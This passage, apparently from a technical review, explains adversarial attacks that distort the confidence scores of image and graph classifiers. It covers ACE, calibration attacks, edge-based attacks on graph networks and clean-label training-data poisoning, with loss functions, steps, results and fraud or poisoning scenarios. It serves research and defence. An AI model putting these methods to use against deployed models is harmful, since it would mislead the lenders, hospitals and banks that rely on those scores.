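$$\kappa(x_1) \le \kappa(x_2) \iff \Pr[\hat{y}(x_2) \neq y_2] \le \Pr[\hat{y}(x_1) \neq y_1].$$

This means the less confident prediction is more likely to be wrong. The most harmful attack reverses the second inequality, so that the more confident prediction is more likely to be wrong.

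Suppose a model makes ten predictions and two of them are wrong. If the wrong ones have the lowest confidence, a user who accepts the five most confident predictions (50% coverage) gets no errors. If the wrong ones have the highest confidence, two of the five accepted predictions are wrong, an error rate of 40%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rises from 0.03 to 0.49, but accuracy stays at 80%.

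Recalibration that passes every score through the same increasing function can't undo this damage, because it preserves the ranking of the scores (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several training methods that make labels harder to flip also make the ranking worse.

### The algorithm

ACE handles each input separately and takes a single step, like FGSM:

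1. Compute the gradient of the confidence score with respect to the input and keep only its sign, $\eta = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x))$.
2. If the prediction is right, lower the confidence by moving to $\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon\eta$. If it is wrong, raise the confidence by moving to $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\eta$.
3. Check the target's label for $\tilde{x}$. If it has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and repeat the second step from the original input, up to a fixed limit (15 tries in the experiments).
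4. If no try preserves the label, return the original input.

A white-box attacker takes the gradient from the target itself, and a black-box attacker takes it from an ensemble of substitutes.

These changes can be smaller than the ones that cause misclassification because no input has to cross a decision boundary. The earlier classifier had logits of 3, 1 and 0 and a confidence of 0.84. To flip its label, an attacker has to close the gap of 2 between the top two logits. Lowering the top logit by only 0.5 reduces the confidence to 0.77, below that of a wrong prediction at 0.80. In the earlier linear model with 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.001, closing the gap requires changing each input by about 0.013, while the smaller shift requires about 0.003. If the attacker also raises the confidence of the wrong prediction, each prediction needs a smaller change.

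Even a partly successful ACE attack does harm, because it only has to give one wrong prediction a higher confidence than one right prediction. An ordinary attack that stops short of the decision boundary fails, because the label is still correct. If ACE lifts only one of the two errors in the example into the top five, a user at 50% coverage already has an error rate of 20%.

### Results on ImageNet

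Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000 for five standard networks, with the top softmax probability as the confidence score.

| Network | Accuracy | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 456.6 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
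| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 300.9 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 317.8 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 359.7 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 298.2 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

The last two columns follow from each network's error rate, $r$. If a user accepts predictions in random order, the expected risk is $r$ at every coverage level, so the AURC is also $r$. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this baseline to judge confidence scores for identifying molecules. If all the errors come first, the risk is 1 until coverage reaches $r$ and then $r$ divided by the coverage, which averages to $r(1 + \ln(1/r))$. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because a user who accepts every prediction also accepts the errors. By the formula in Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for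 Deep Neural Classifiers*, the best possible value for ResNet50 is about 31.

ResNet50's AURC rose from 69.9 to 456.6 under the black-box attack, while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. Ranking its predictions at random would have given 240, so a user would have done better to ignore the confidence scores. The other four networks' rankings were also worse than random, but by smaller margins. ResNet50 was probably affected most because the attacker's substitute models were ten other ResNet50 networks. At the smaller black-box budget of 0.005, only ResNet50's ranking was worse than random.

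The white-box attack came close to a complete reversal with a tenth of the budget. For EfficientNetB0, nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

Galil and El-Yaniv stress how small the changes are, but some are too small to store in an ordinary image file, whose brightness levels are 0.0039 apart. ACE often shrank its step to preserve the label, and in the white-box attack on ResNet50 the average step was 0.0022. Rounding to the nearest level would erase or distort many of these changes, so the white-box results apply mainly to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly to the network. The black-box attack on ResNet50 changed each value by 0.021 on average, about five levels, and would survive rounding.

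A larger budget sometimes did less harm. At coverage levels above 0.6, VGG16 made more errors under the black-box attack with a budget of 0.005 than with 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that large steps carry some inputs past the region where the gradient is a good guide, and that taking many small steps might fix this. The single-step attacks of Zeng and colleagues on ensembles also weakened at larger budgets, which supports that explanation.

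### Dropout, ensembles and models trained to abstain

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked methods designed to give better confidence scores than softmax, the simplest one. For an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, the black-box attack at a budget of 0.05 raised the AURC from 63.8 to 381 when the substitutes were also ResNet50 networks. With substitutes of other designs (EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG), the AURC reached 290.8. Both figures are worse than the 224 that random ordering would give. Knowing or guessing the target's design therefore helped the attacker, but the attack worked without it.

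For Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction over 30 random passes. A black-box attack with the same budget raised MobileNetV2's AURC from 94.5 to 275.2 and VGG16's from 86.1 to 261.1. The raised values are slightly lower than with softmax, and about what ranking the predictions at random would give. Using 10 passes instead of 30 made almost no difference.

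SelectiveNet is a network that learns both to predict labels and to reject some inputs. One part predicts the label, and another, the selector, decides whether to accept the prediction. Training minimizes the error rate at one chosen coverage level, so the error rate at that level is the relevant measure. Galil and El-Yaniv trained two versions on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker full access.

The version built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of the test photographs, and 0.67% of those predictions were wrong. At the same coverage, an attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the error rate to 8.29%. The highest possible rate is 8.30%, which would require the selector to accept every photograph that the network misclassifies (6.46% of the total). In a test set of 10,000 photographs, the selector accepted about 52 errors before the attack and about 645 of the 646 afterwards. For the version built on ResNet18,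 the error rate rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, and the highest possible rate is 7.98%.

### Why attacking softmax often works better

SelectiveNet's selector decides which predictions to accept, but the strongest attack raised and lowered the softmax score instead. That attack gave the 8.29%, while attacking the selector directly gave 7.72%. Galil and El-Yaniv made the same comparison for Monte Carlo dropout with white-box access. The direct attack follows the gradient of the uncertainty measure that the user sees, and the indirect attack follows the gradient of the softmax score from one ordinary pass with dropout turned off. The table gives the resulting AURC, multiplied by 1,000, at a budget of 0.005.

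| Network | Measure the user sees | Direct attack | Attack through softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy, 30 passes | 587.6 | 622.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy, 10 passes | 587.9 | 625.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance, 10 passes | 453.2 | 624.3 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 30 passes | 433.9 | 502.9 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 10 passes | 521.2 | 408.0 |
| VGG16 | Variance, 10 passes | 414.5 | 565.9 |

The softmax attack did more damage in five of the six cases. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect this is because softmax gives the attacker direct control over the margin, the distance between an input and the decision boundary. Entropy and variance also depend on the margin, because the passes disagree most near the boundary. An attacker who moves the input towards or away from the boundary therefore changes all the measures.

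Step size probably matters as well. For a very small step, the gradient of the measure itself should be the best direction, and the direct attack on entropy was slightly stronger at a budget of 0.00005. Its advantage disappeared at larger budgets, perhaps because the direction that raises softmax stays useful over a longer distance. Direct attacks may remain weaker even when they take many steps. In the 150-step attacks of Ledda and colleagues, raising the probability of the predicted class also worked better against dropout than minimising the variance directly.

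This makes the black-box attack easier, because an attacker who doesn't know how the target measures uncertainty can attack the substitutes' softmax scores.

### The attacker has to know which predictions are wrong

ACE needs the true label of every input to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence. The experiments took these labels from the test sets, so they show the damage that an attacker who knows every label can do. The maximum miscalibration attack in *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) is built on the same rule and also needs the true labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) contrasts ACE with attacks that raise or lower uncertainty on all inputs, which need no labels.

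Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could substitute another accurate model for the true labels and treat any disagreement between the two models as an error by the target. This fails when both models make the same mistake, because the attacker assumes the prediction is right and lowers its confidence, which helps the user. It also fails when the target is right and the substitute is wrong. Image classifiers often share errors, so this could weaken the attack considerably, but Galil and El-Yaniv did not measure by how much.

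Some attackers don't need a second model. A borrower who plans to default already knows that a prediction of repayment is wrong, and has to alter only one application. Galil and El-Yaniv also describe an attacker who raises confidence in every approval and lowers it in every refusal, regardless of which predictions are correct. This could lead a lender to make bad loans, even though it would not generally make wrong predictions look surer than right ones.

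An attacker who knows only which inputs are unfamiliar to the model can also change which predictions look most certain. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and tested it on an equal mixture of digits and letters. They raised the entropy of the model's predictions for digits and lowered it for letters. Before the attack, a user who kept the most certain predictions kept mostly digits and had high accuracy. After it, accuracy fell sharply whatever share of the predictions the user kept. Raising the entropy was easier than lowering it, which suggests that an attacker with limited means would do better to make right answers look uncertain than to make wrong ones look certain.

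### Whether ensembles resist

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted ACE better than single networks, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones. Ledda and colleagues found five-member ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested. The table gives Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box results for ResNet50 ensembles on ImageNet, again as AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Networks in the ensemble | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
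|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228 | 565 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 222 | 556 |

The ensemble's advantage is large at the smaller budget, where the single network's ranking is already worse than random but the ten-member ensemble's is still useful. Little of the advantage remains at the larger budget. More than half of the 45-point difference between one network and ten comes from accuracy, because an ensemble makes fewer errors and so has a lower worst possible AURC.

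The disagreement is therefore most likely due to the size of the attack. Ledda and colleagues used budgets of up to 8/255, or 0.031, and 150 steps instead of one. Both groups' white-box attackers had the ensemble's parameters, so access does not explain why those results differ. Access does matter in Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box tests, because the attacker had to guess the gradient from other networks. In those tests, a five-member ensemble again did better than a single network (381 against 456.6).

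Another difference is that Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared them with dropout. An ensemble can be harder to attack than a single network but easier to attack than dropout. It may be easier to attack than dropout because it consists of the same five networks every time, so an attacker can adjust the input until those five agree. Dropout draws new random versions of the network for each prediction, and some will differ from the ones the attacker used.

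The metrics differ too. Ledda and colleagues' main evidence on familiar photographs was that the ensembles' variance fell further than dropout's. A fall in variance does not change the AURC if the inputs stay in the same order. But the difference in metrics can't be the whole explanation, because their test with unfamiliar photographs did measure the order, and the ensembles failed that test as well. The attack in that test only lowered uncertainty, and only for the unfamiliar photographs, whereas ACE also has to raise it for the right predictions.

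The datasets may have contributed. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. The ResNet50 ensembles misclassified more than a fifth of the ImageNet photographs, so many predictions on ImageNet start close to a decision boundary. Neither study varied the dataset while holding the attack and the ensemble fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Ledda and colleagues expected ensembles of more networks to be more robust, and Galil and El-Yaniv's figures support this for weak attacks. The evidence supports using an ensemble against an attacker who lacks the parameters and can change each pixel only slightly, but not relying on one against an attacker who has the parameters and can change each pixel by one intensity level or more.

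## Attacks that break the match between confidence and accuracy

The area under the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but many users act on the scores' values. If a hospital's doctors recheck every scan below 90% confidence, an attacker who lowers every score to around 50% makes them recheck every scan, even if the order stays the same. Calibration attacks cause this kind of harm by keeping the predicted labels fixed and moving confidence away from accuracy, which raises the expected calibration error (ECE). Obadinma and colleagues studied four such attacks on image classifiers.

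### Four attacks from two losses

Let $k$ be the class that the model predicts for an image $x$, and let $\hat{p}_j(\tilde{x})$ be the probability it gives to class $j$ for the altered image $\tilde{x}$. The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the two most likely classes, and the overconfidence attack minimises the distance between the top probability and 1:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{under}} = \hat{p}_k(\tilde{x}) - \max_{j \neq k} \hat{p}_j(\tilde{x}), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{\text{over}} = 1 - \hat{p}_k(\tilde{x}).$$

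Both attacks must stay within the perturbation budget and leave the predicted label unchanged, so $\hat{y}(\tilde{x}) = \hat{y}(x)$. For the earlier classifier with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the underconfidence loss starts at 0.73 and the overconfidence loss at 0.16.

The other two attacks combine these losses. Like ACE, the maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in right ones, and it is the only one of the four that needs the true labels. The random confidence attack draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image, where $K$ is the number of classes, and raises or lowers the confidence to that target. The resulting scores look less extreme than those from the other attacks, but they are useless for judging whether a prediction is right.

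All four attacks run the same loop. The attacker proposes a change to the image and queries the model. The attacker keeps the change if the loss has fallen and the label is the same, and otherwise discards it. The loop ends when the loss drops below 0.01, when a random confidence attack hits its target, or when the attacker runs out of iterations.

The black-box version uses Square Attack to propose changes to the image. Square Attack is a random search that recolours square patches and needs no gradients. It normally begins by altering the whole image, but Obadinma and colleagues removed that step because it tended to flip the label. They allowed 1,000 queries per image instead of the usual 10,000, and each pixel value could change by at most 0.05. Unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker, this one doesn't need a substitute model, but it does need the target's class probabilities,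 so a service that returns only labels would block it.

The white-box version uses ten steps of PGD with the same budget. Each full step can change a pixel value by 5/255, which often moves the image across the decision boundary. To avoid this, the attack discards 95% of the pixel changes in each step when lowering confidence and 20% when raising it.

### The highest possible calibration error

Suppose a model has accuracy $q$ and the attacker fully controls its confidence. A wrong prediction does the most damage at a confidence of 1. A right one does the most damage at the lowest possible confidence, which is $1/K$, because the largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to one can't be smaller. The right predictions then fall into one bin, with an accuracy of 1 and a confidence of $1/K$. The wrong ones fall into another, with an accuracy of 0 and a confidence of 1. Weighting the two gaps by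 their shares of the predictions gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q)\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

For a model with an accuracy of 0.881 on 100 classes, the bound is $1 - 0.881/100 = 0.991$. With two classes it would be 0.56, because confidence could not go below 0.5.

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with this accuracy on CIFAR-100. The maximum miscalibration attack raised its ECE from 0.052 to 0.606, using about 73 queries per image on average. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, which compares cumulative confidence with cumulative accuracy and doesn't depend on a choice of bins, rose from 0.035 to 0.497.

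They attribute the gap between 0.606 and the bound to the limit on iterations. That can't be the main reason, because the ECE had almost stopped rising after 500 of the 1,000 iterations. The underconfidence loss is a more likely cause. It reaches zero as soon as the top two classes tie, and they can tie at 0.5 each. If every correct prediction stopped at 0.5 and every wrong one reached 1, the ECE would be $0.881 \times 0.5 + 0.119 = 0.56$, close to the measured value. The measured ECE is slightly higher because other classes usually hold some probability, so the top two tie a little below 0.5.

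A different loss can push the confidence further down. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, add two terms, one that favours the true label and one, with weight $\lambda$, that favours equal probabilities for all classes. The sum is smallest when the true class has probability

$$\frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, the target confidence is 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each other class. The model still predicts the right label, but with half the 0.5 confidence of a two-way tie. In one example, a network's confidence that a photograph showed a Samoyed dog fell from 40.1% to 2.3%, and the label stayed correct. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the target confidence but also narrows the true class's lead, so more labels change in practice. The draft's tables comparing this attack with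 the underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues are blank, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Pushing every score as far as possible in the harmful direction maximises the ECE only if the attacker has full control. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that a smaller budget can change the best strategy. For example, with bins 0.1 wide, an attacker might be able to lower the confidence of a correct prediction from 0.95 to 0.62 and raise that of an incorrect one to 0.68. Doing both puts the two predictions in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is only 0.15. If the attacker leaves the correct prediction at 0.95, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.68, and the ECE is 0.365. Finding the worst case therefore requires choosing a bin for each prediction. *Towards Certification*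 treats this as an optimisation problem, and *CalCErt* (2026) bounds the error of each bin separately for medical images.

### Results on photographs and traffic signs

Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which uses the attention mechanism of language models instead of convolutions. They used 500 test images each from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the ECE before and after each attack. Every attack except the one in the last column is black-box.

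| Model and images | Accuracy | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Random | Maximum | Maximum, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.187 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.226 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.549 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
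| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.364 | 0.415 | 0.488 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.454 | 0.519 | 0.302 |

Knowing the true labels gave the attacker little advantage. The maximum miscalibration attack uses them, but the underconfidence attack came close to it in every row and beat it in one. These models classify most images correctly, so both attacks lower the models' confidence on nearly every image. The labels matter much more to an attacker who wants to reverse the confidence ranking, as in ACE.

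Model size had no consistent effect on the damage. Under the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.531 for an 18-layer ResNet, 0.606 for a 50-layer ResNet and 0.539 for a 152-layer ResNet, though the attack needed more queries on the larger networks. Networks trained on very unequal numbers of images per class ended up worse calibrated than those trained on balanced data.

The white-box attacks did less damage than the black-box ones in five of the six cases, although a white-box attacker knows more. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the most effective gradient steps are also the most likely to flip the label, and their attack has to reject steps that do. This is a weakness of their version of PGD. With a budget of 2/255, about a sixth of theirs, Emde and colleagues raised the calibration error of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted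 label. They measured the error with bins that each hold the same number of predictions. Their strongest attack lowers the probability of the true class, which reduces confidence in correct predictions and tends to raise it in wrong ones. A version that only lowers the confidence of the predicted class, and so needs no true labels, raised the error to 25.2%.

Emde and colleagues describe another motive for such attacks. Banks and hospitals that depend on confidence scores may monitor calibration and withdraw a model when it deteriorates. An attacker can therefore take the system offline by making calibration bad enough for the operator to notice.

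### Why the two directions differ

The overconfidence attack raised the ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.996, but its ECE reached only 0.124. If every confidence score rises to 1, the ECE equals the error rate, $1 - q$, which is 0.119 for this model and 0.028 for the ResNet on traffic signs. If every score falls to $1/K$, the ECE is $q - 1/K$, or 0.871 on CIFAR-100. An attack can therefore increase an accurate model's ECE much more by lowering its confidence than by raising it.

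The overconfidence attack clearly improved the ECE in three of the six cases in the table, all involving the ViT, which was underconfident to begin with. On CIFAR-100 its average confidence was 0.882 and its accuracy 0.935, so raising the confidence brought the two closer together. Such an attack can still do harm even if the resulting ECE is low, because a user can't pick out the errors if every prediction has nearly the same confidence.

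Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it by the same amount. Obadinma and colleagues selected images that the model classified with close to 90% or 80% confidence, and counted the queries needed to move that confidence by ten percentage points. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, lowering the confidence from 90% took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. From 80%, lowering it took 6.5 and raising it took 9.8. For the ViT, lowering it from 90% took 20 queries and raising it took 884.

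The softmax function explains part of the difference. In a two-class model, the gap between the logits is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the confidence. Going from 90% to 80% changes this gap by 0.8, but going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4, and no finite gap gives 100%. Going from 80% to 90% changes the gap by 0.81, which is 1.5 times the change of 0.54 from 80% to 70%. This ratio matches the ResNet's query counts, but it doesn't explain why the ViT needed six times as many queries to go up from 80% as to go down.

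The full overconfidence attack nevertheless needed few queries against the ResNet on CIFAR-100, with an average of 16 and a median of 1. More than half of the images already had a confidence above 99%, so the attack stopped immediately on them.

### Transfer to other models

Obadinma and colleagues tested whether images made to attack one model would also harm another. They altered CIFAR-100 images to lower the ViT's confidence, then gave them to the ResNet. The ResNet's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.104 with images from Square Attack and to 0.196 with images from PGD. PGD was the weaker attack on the ViT, so a developer can't judge the risk to other models from the damage to the one under attack.

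They also tried an ensemble that averages the outputs of the ViT and the ResNet. Its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.091 with Square Attack but only to 0.048 with PGD, because its accuracy fell along with its confidence. The PGD images lowered its average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, so the accuracy must have fallen from at least 0.892 to 0.685 or less. By the same reasoning, it fell to below 0.80 with Square Attack.

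The attacker had checked the labels only on the ViT, so they could change on the ensemble. A calibration attack that transfers can therefore become an ordinary attack on accuracy, which the operator is more likely to notice.

### Detection

Standard detectors of adversarial examples use traces that an attack leaves in the network's internal representation of an image. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the image's nearest neighbours are spread around it. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image lies from the typical members of the nearest class. SpectralDefense checks for unusual frequencies in the network's internal feature maps. The table gives, for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, how often each detector scores an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one, compared with 50% for guessing.

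| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |

Calibration attacks leave an image's predicted class unchanged, unlike ordinary attacks, so detectors have less to find. LID performs close to chance on two of the attacks, but the Mahalanobis detector still works fairly well. The white-box results vary even more. All three detectors scored at least 88% against white-box overconfidence attacks on every dataset, but against the white-box maximum miscalibration attack, SpectralDefense scored 99% on traffic signs and 64% on Caltech-101. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are less reliable for calibration attacks. Their figures support this, but a developer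 who picked the right detector for the data would still catch many of the attacks.

Tracking average confidence is a simpler check that may also work, and it needs no true labels. The maximum miscalibration attack lowered the ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.502, which anyone logging confidence scores would see. An attacker can avoid such a drop by altering only a few inputs, but then the ECE over all inputs barely changes either.

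### Changing edges instead of pixels

Later work extends calibration attacks beyond images. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the confidence that language models express in words. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack graph neural networks in *The Confidence Trap*. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a bank's transaction network, and each node's prediction depends partly on the nodes connected to it. The attacker adds edges (connections between nodes), for example by making fake transactions, or removes them.

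A fraudster could make many transactions with trusted accounts, so that the model becomes very confident that the fraudster's account is legitimate. If the model already classifies the account as fraudulent, the fraudster could trade with a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts to lower the model's confidence from, say, 99% to 60%. The label would still be "fraudulent", but the bank might no longer block the account automatically.

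Dang and colleagues give the attacker full access to the model but allow changes only to edges that touch the target node. They first applied the two losses of Obadinma and colleagues directly. The gradient with respect to each possible edge estimates how much adding or removing that edge would change the loss, and the attacker repeatedly picks the edge with the largest estimated effect. This worked well for raising confidence but often failed to lower it.

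The main difficulty is that an edge is either present or absent, so changing a single edge can move a node across the decision boundary. An attacker who changes pixels can instead approach the boundary in small steps and stop just before it. Many attacks ended before making any change, mostly on nodes with a confidence of around 0.55, where every promising edge flipped the label. Always taking the edge with the largest immediate effect also left attacks with no way to progress. The gap loss has the same weakness as on images, because a tie between two classes is enough to minimize it.

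*The Confidence Trap* changes the attack in four ways. It replaces the gap loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and equal probabilities for all $C$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \hat{p}_k \log (C\,\hat{p}_k).$$

This reaches zero only when every class has probability $1/C$. The attack also estimates what each edge would do to the lead of the top class $m$ over the runner-up $n$:

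$$R = \hat{p}_m - \hat{p}_n + \frac{\partial(\hat{p}_m - \hat{p}_n)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij},$$

where $\Delta A_{ij}$ is 1 for adding the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ and −1 for removing it. A negative $R$ means that the edge would probably flip the label. Multiplying each edge's estimated effect by $R$ moves such edges to the bottom of the list. If the label flips anyway, the attack switches to a loss that restores it. Finally, the attack uses beam search, which keeps the five best altered graphs at each step instead of only one, and makes at most five changes.

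In a test on 100 nodes, the direct method succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. The new attack succeeded on all 100 and lowered it by 0.36, but took about twice as long. Flipping edges at random also succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.24. An attacker without access to the model could therefore lower confidence about two thirds as much as the new attack does, and ordinary changes in a graph may disturb confidence too.

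How much each change mattered depended on the data. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, a model calibrated with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.045 without an attack and 0.048 under the direct method. The new loss alone raised it to 0.073, and the full attack raised it to 0.089. On PubMed, another citation network, the ECE stayed at about 0.074 until the attack used beam search, which raised it to 0.135. PubMed has only three classes, so a two-way tie is already fairly close to equal probabilities for all three, and the new loss makes less difference.

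These values are probably not comparable to the larger 0.606 on images. If a well-calibrated model's confidence falls by 0.36 and the labels stay fixed, its usual ECE should rise by about 0.36. But the proofs in *The Confidence Trap* use a class-wise ECE, which averages the error over all the classes, including those the model gives a low probability. Cora has seven classes, so a fall of 0.36 in the top class and an equal rise spread over the others would give about $0.72/7 = 0.10$, close to the reported figure.

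Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For underconfidence, this follows from the formula $q - 1/K$. For overconfidence, they derive an ECE of $((K-2)q + 1)/K$, which can't be right. A model that is always correct and always certain is perfectly calibrated, yet with $q = 1$ the formula gives it an error of $(K-1)/K$. The mistake is that they count correct predictions of other classes as errors. Their measurements agree with the simpler reasoning used for images. Under the overconfidence attack, the ECE on four citation networks stayed between 0.018 and 0.088, and in several cases it was lower than before the attack.

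## Corrupting training data to distort uncertainty

An attacker who alters inputs has to change each one before it reaches the model, which often isn't possible. A hospital's scanner may send images straight to the model, so no outsider can alter a patient's scan. But the hospital may have trained the model partly on images from public archives, which accept contributions from many people. An attacker who plants crafted images in such an archive can still influence how the model treats a patient's scan.

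An attacker who poisons training data has to act before the model exists, usually without seeing the rest of the data, and can't test a change on the finished model and try again. The crafted examples are also a small share of the total, though a small share can be enough. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which computes provable limits on the damage from poisoning, cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data caused misclassifications the attacker had chosen. The paper distinguishes bounded attacks, which restrict how far the attacker may change each training example, from unbounded ones, which insert arbitrary examples. Bounded changes are harder for someone inspecting the data to notice.

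### Poison with correct labels

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned training images are correctly labeled and so harder to notice. The attacker supplies only the images, and a trustworthy person labels them. Backdoor attacks need a trigger in the test input, but this attack makes the model misclassify a chosen test image that nobody has altered. When the developer retrained only the last layer of a network that tells dogs from fish, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 57% for an earlier method. When the developer retrained every layer, the attack needed 50 poison images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

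Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, dropped the earlier assumption that the attacker knows the model's parameters, and still succeeded more than half the time while poisoning 1% of the training set. They crafted several poison images that surround the target in feature space, the space of the network's internal representations.

They wanted a wrong label, but surrounding the target also controls confidence. Let $f(x)$ be the representation of image $x$ just before the last layer, and suppose the target $t$ lies among the poison images $p_1, \dots, p_J$, so that $f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j)$ with positive weights $c_j$ that add up to one. The last layer computes the logits as a linear function of $f$, so the target's logits are the same weighted average of the poison images' logits. The usual training loss, $-\log \hat{p}_y$,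 is a convex function of the logits, which gives

$$-\log \hat{p}_y(t) \;\le\; \sum_j c_j \bigl(-\log \hat{p}_y(p_j)\bigr).$$

If the poison images surround the target in feature space and the model learns to give each of them its correct label $y$ with at least 95% confidence, it must also assign $y$ to the target with at least 95% confidence. The developer's ordinary training raises the model's confidence on the poison images, and therefore on the target. The same argument applies to DUQ, because a target surrounded by poison images can't be further from a class centre than the furthest of them. An ensemble makes the attack harder, since the poison images have to surround the target in every network's feature space. Retraining also changes the representations, so poison images that surround the target in the attacker's network may not do so in the developer's.

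*Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) uses clean-label poisoning to distort a model's uncertainty estimates. Zeng and colleagues' 2022 attack altered unfamiliar images until a model accepted them, whereas this one leaves the unfamiliar image unchanged and alters the training data around it. The attacker picks one out-of-distribution target that a clean model would reject for low confidence. Training on the poisoned data creates a false region of high confidence around that target, so the model accepts it.

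An out-of-distribution target is probably easier to attack than an ordinary one, because it has few training images of any class near it. An ordinary photograph of a dog has many training photographs of dogs near it, which pull the model towards the right answer. The attacker also has no correct label to overcome, because an out-of-distribution image belongs to none of the model's classes.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on several image datasets and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that leading uncertainty methods can be extremely vulnerable to it. The attack didn't reduce the model's overall performance, so it is hard to find by testing. A developer would have to try the one input that the attacker targeted.

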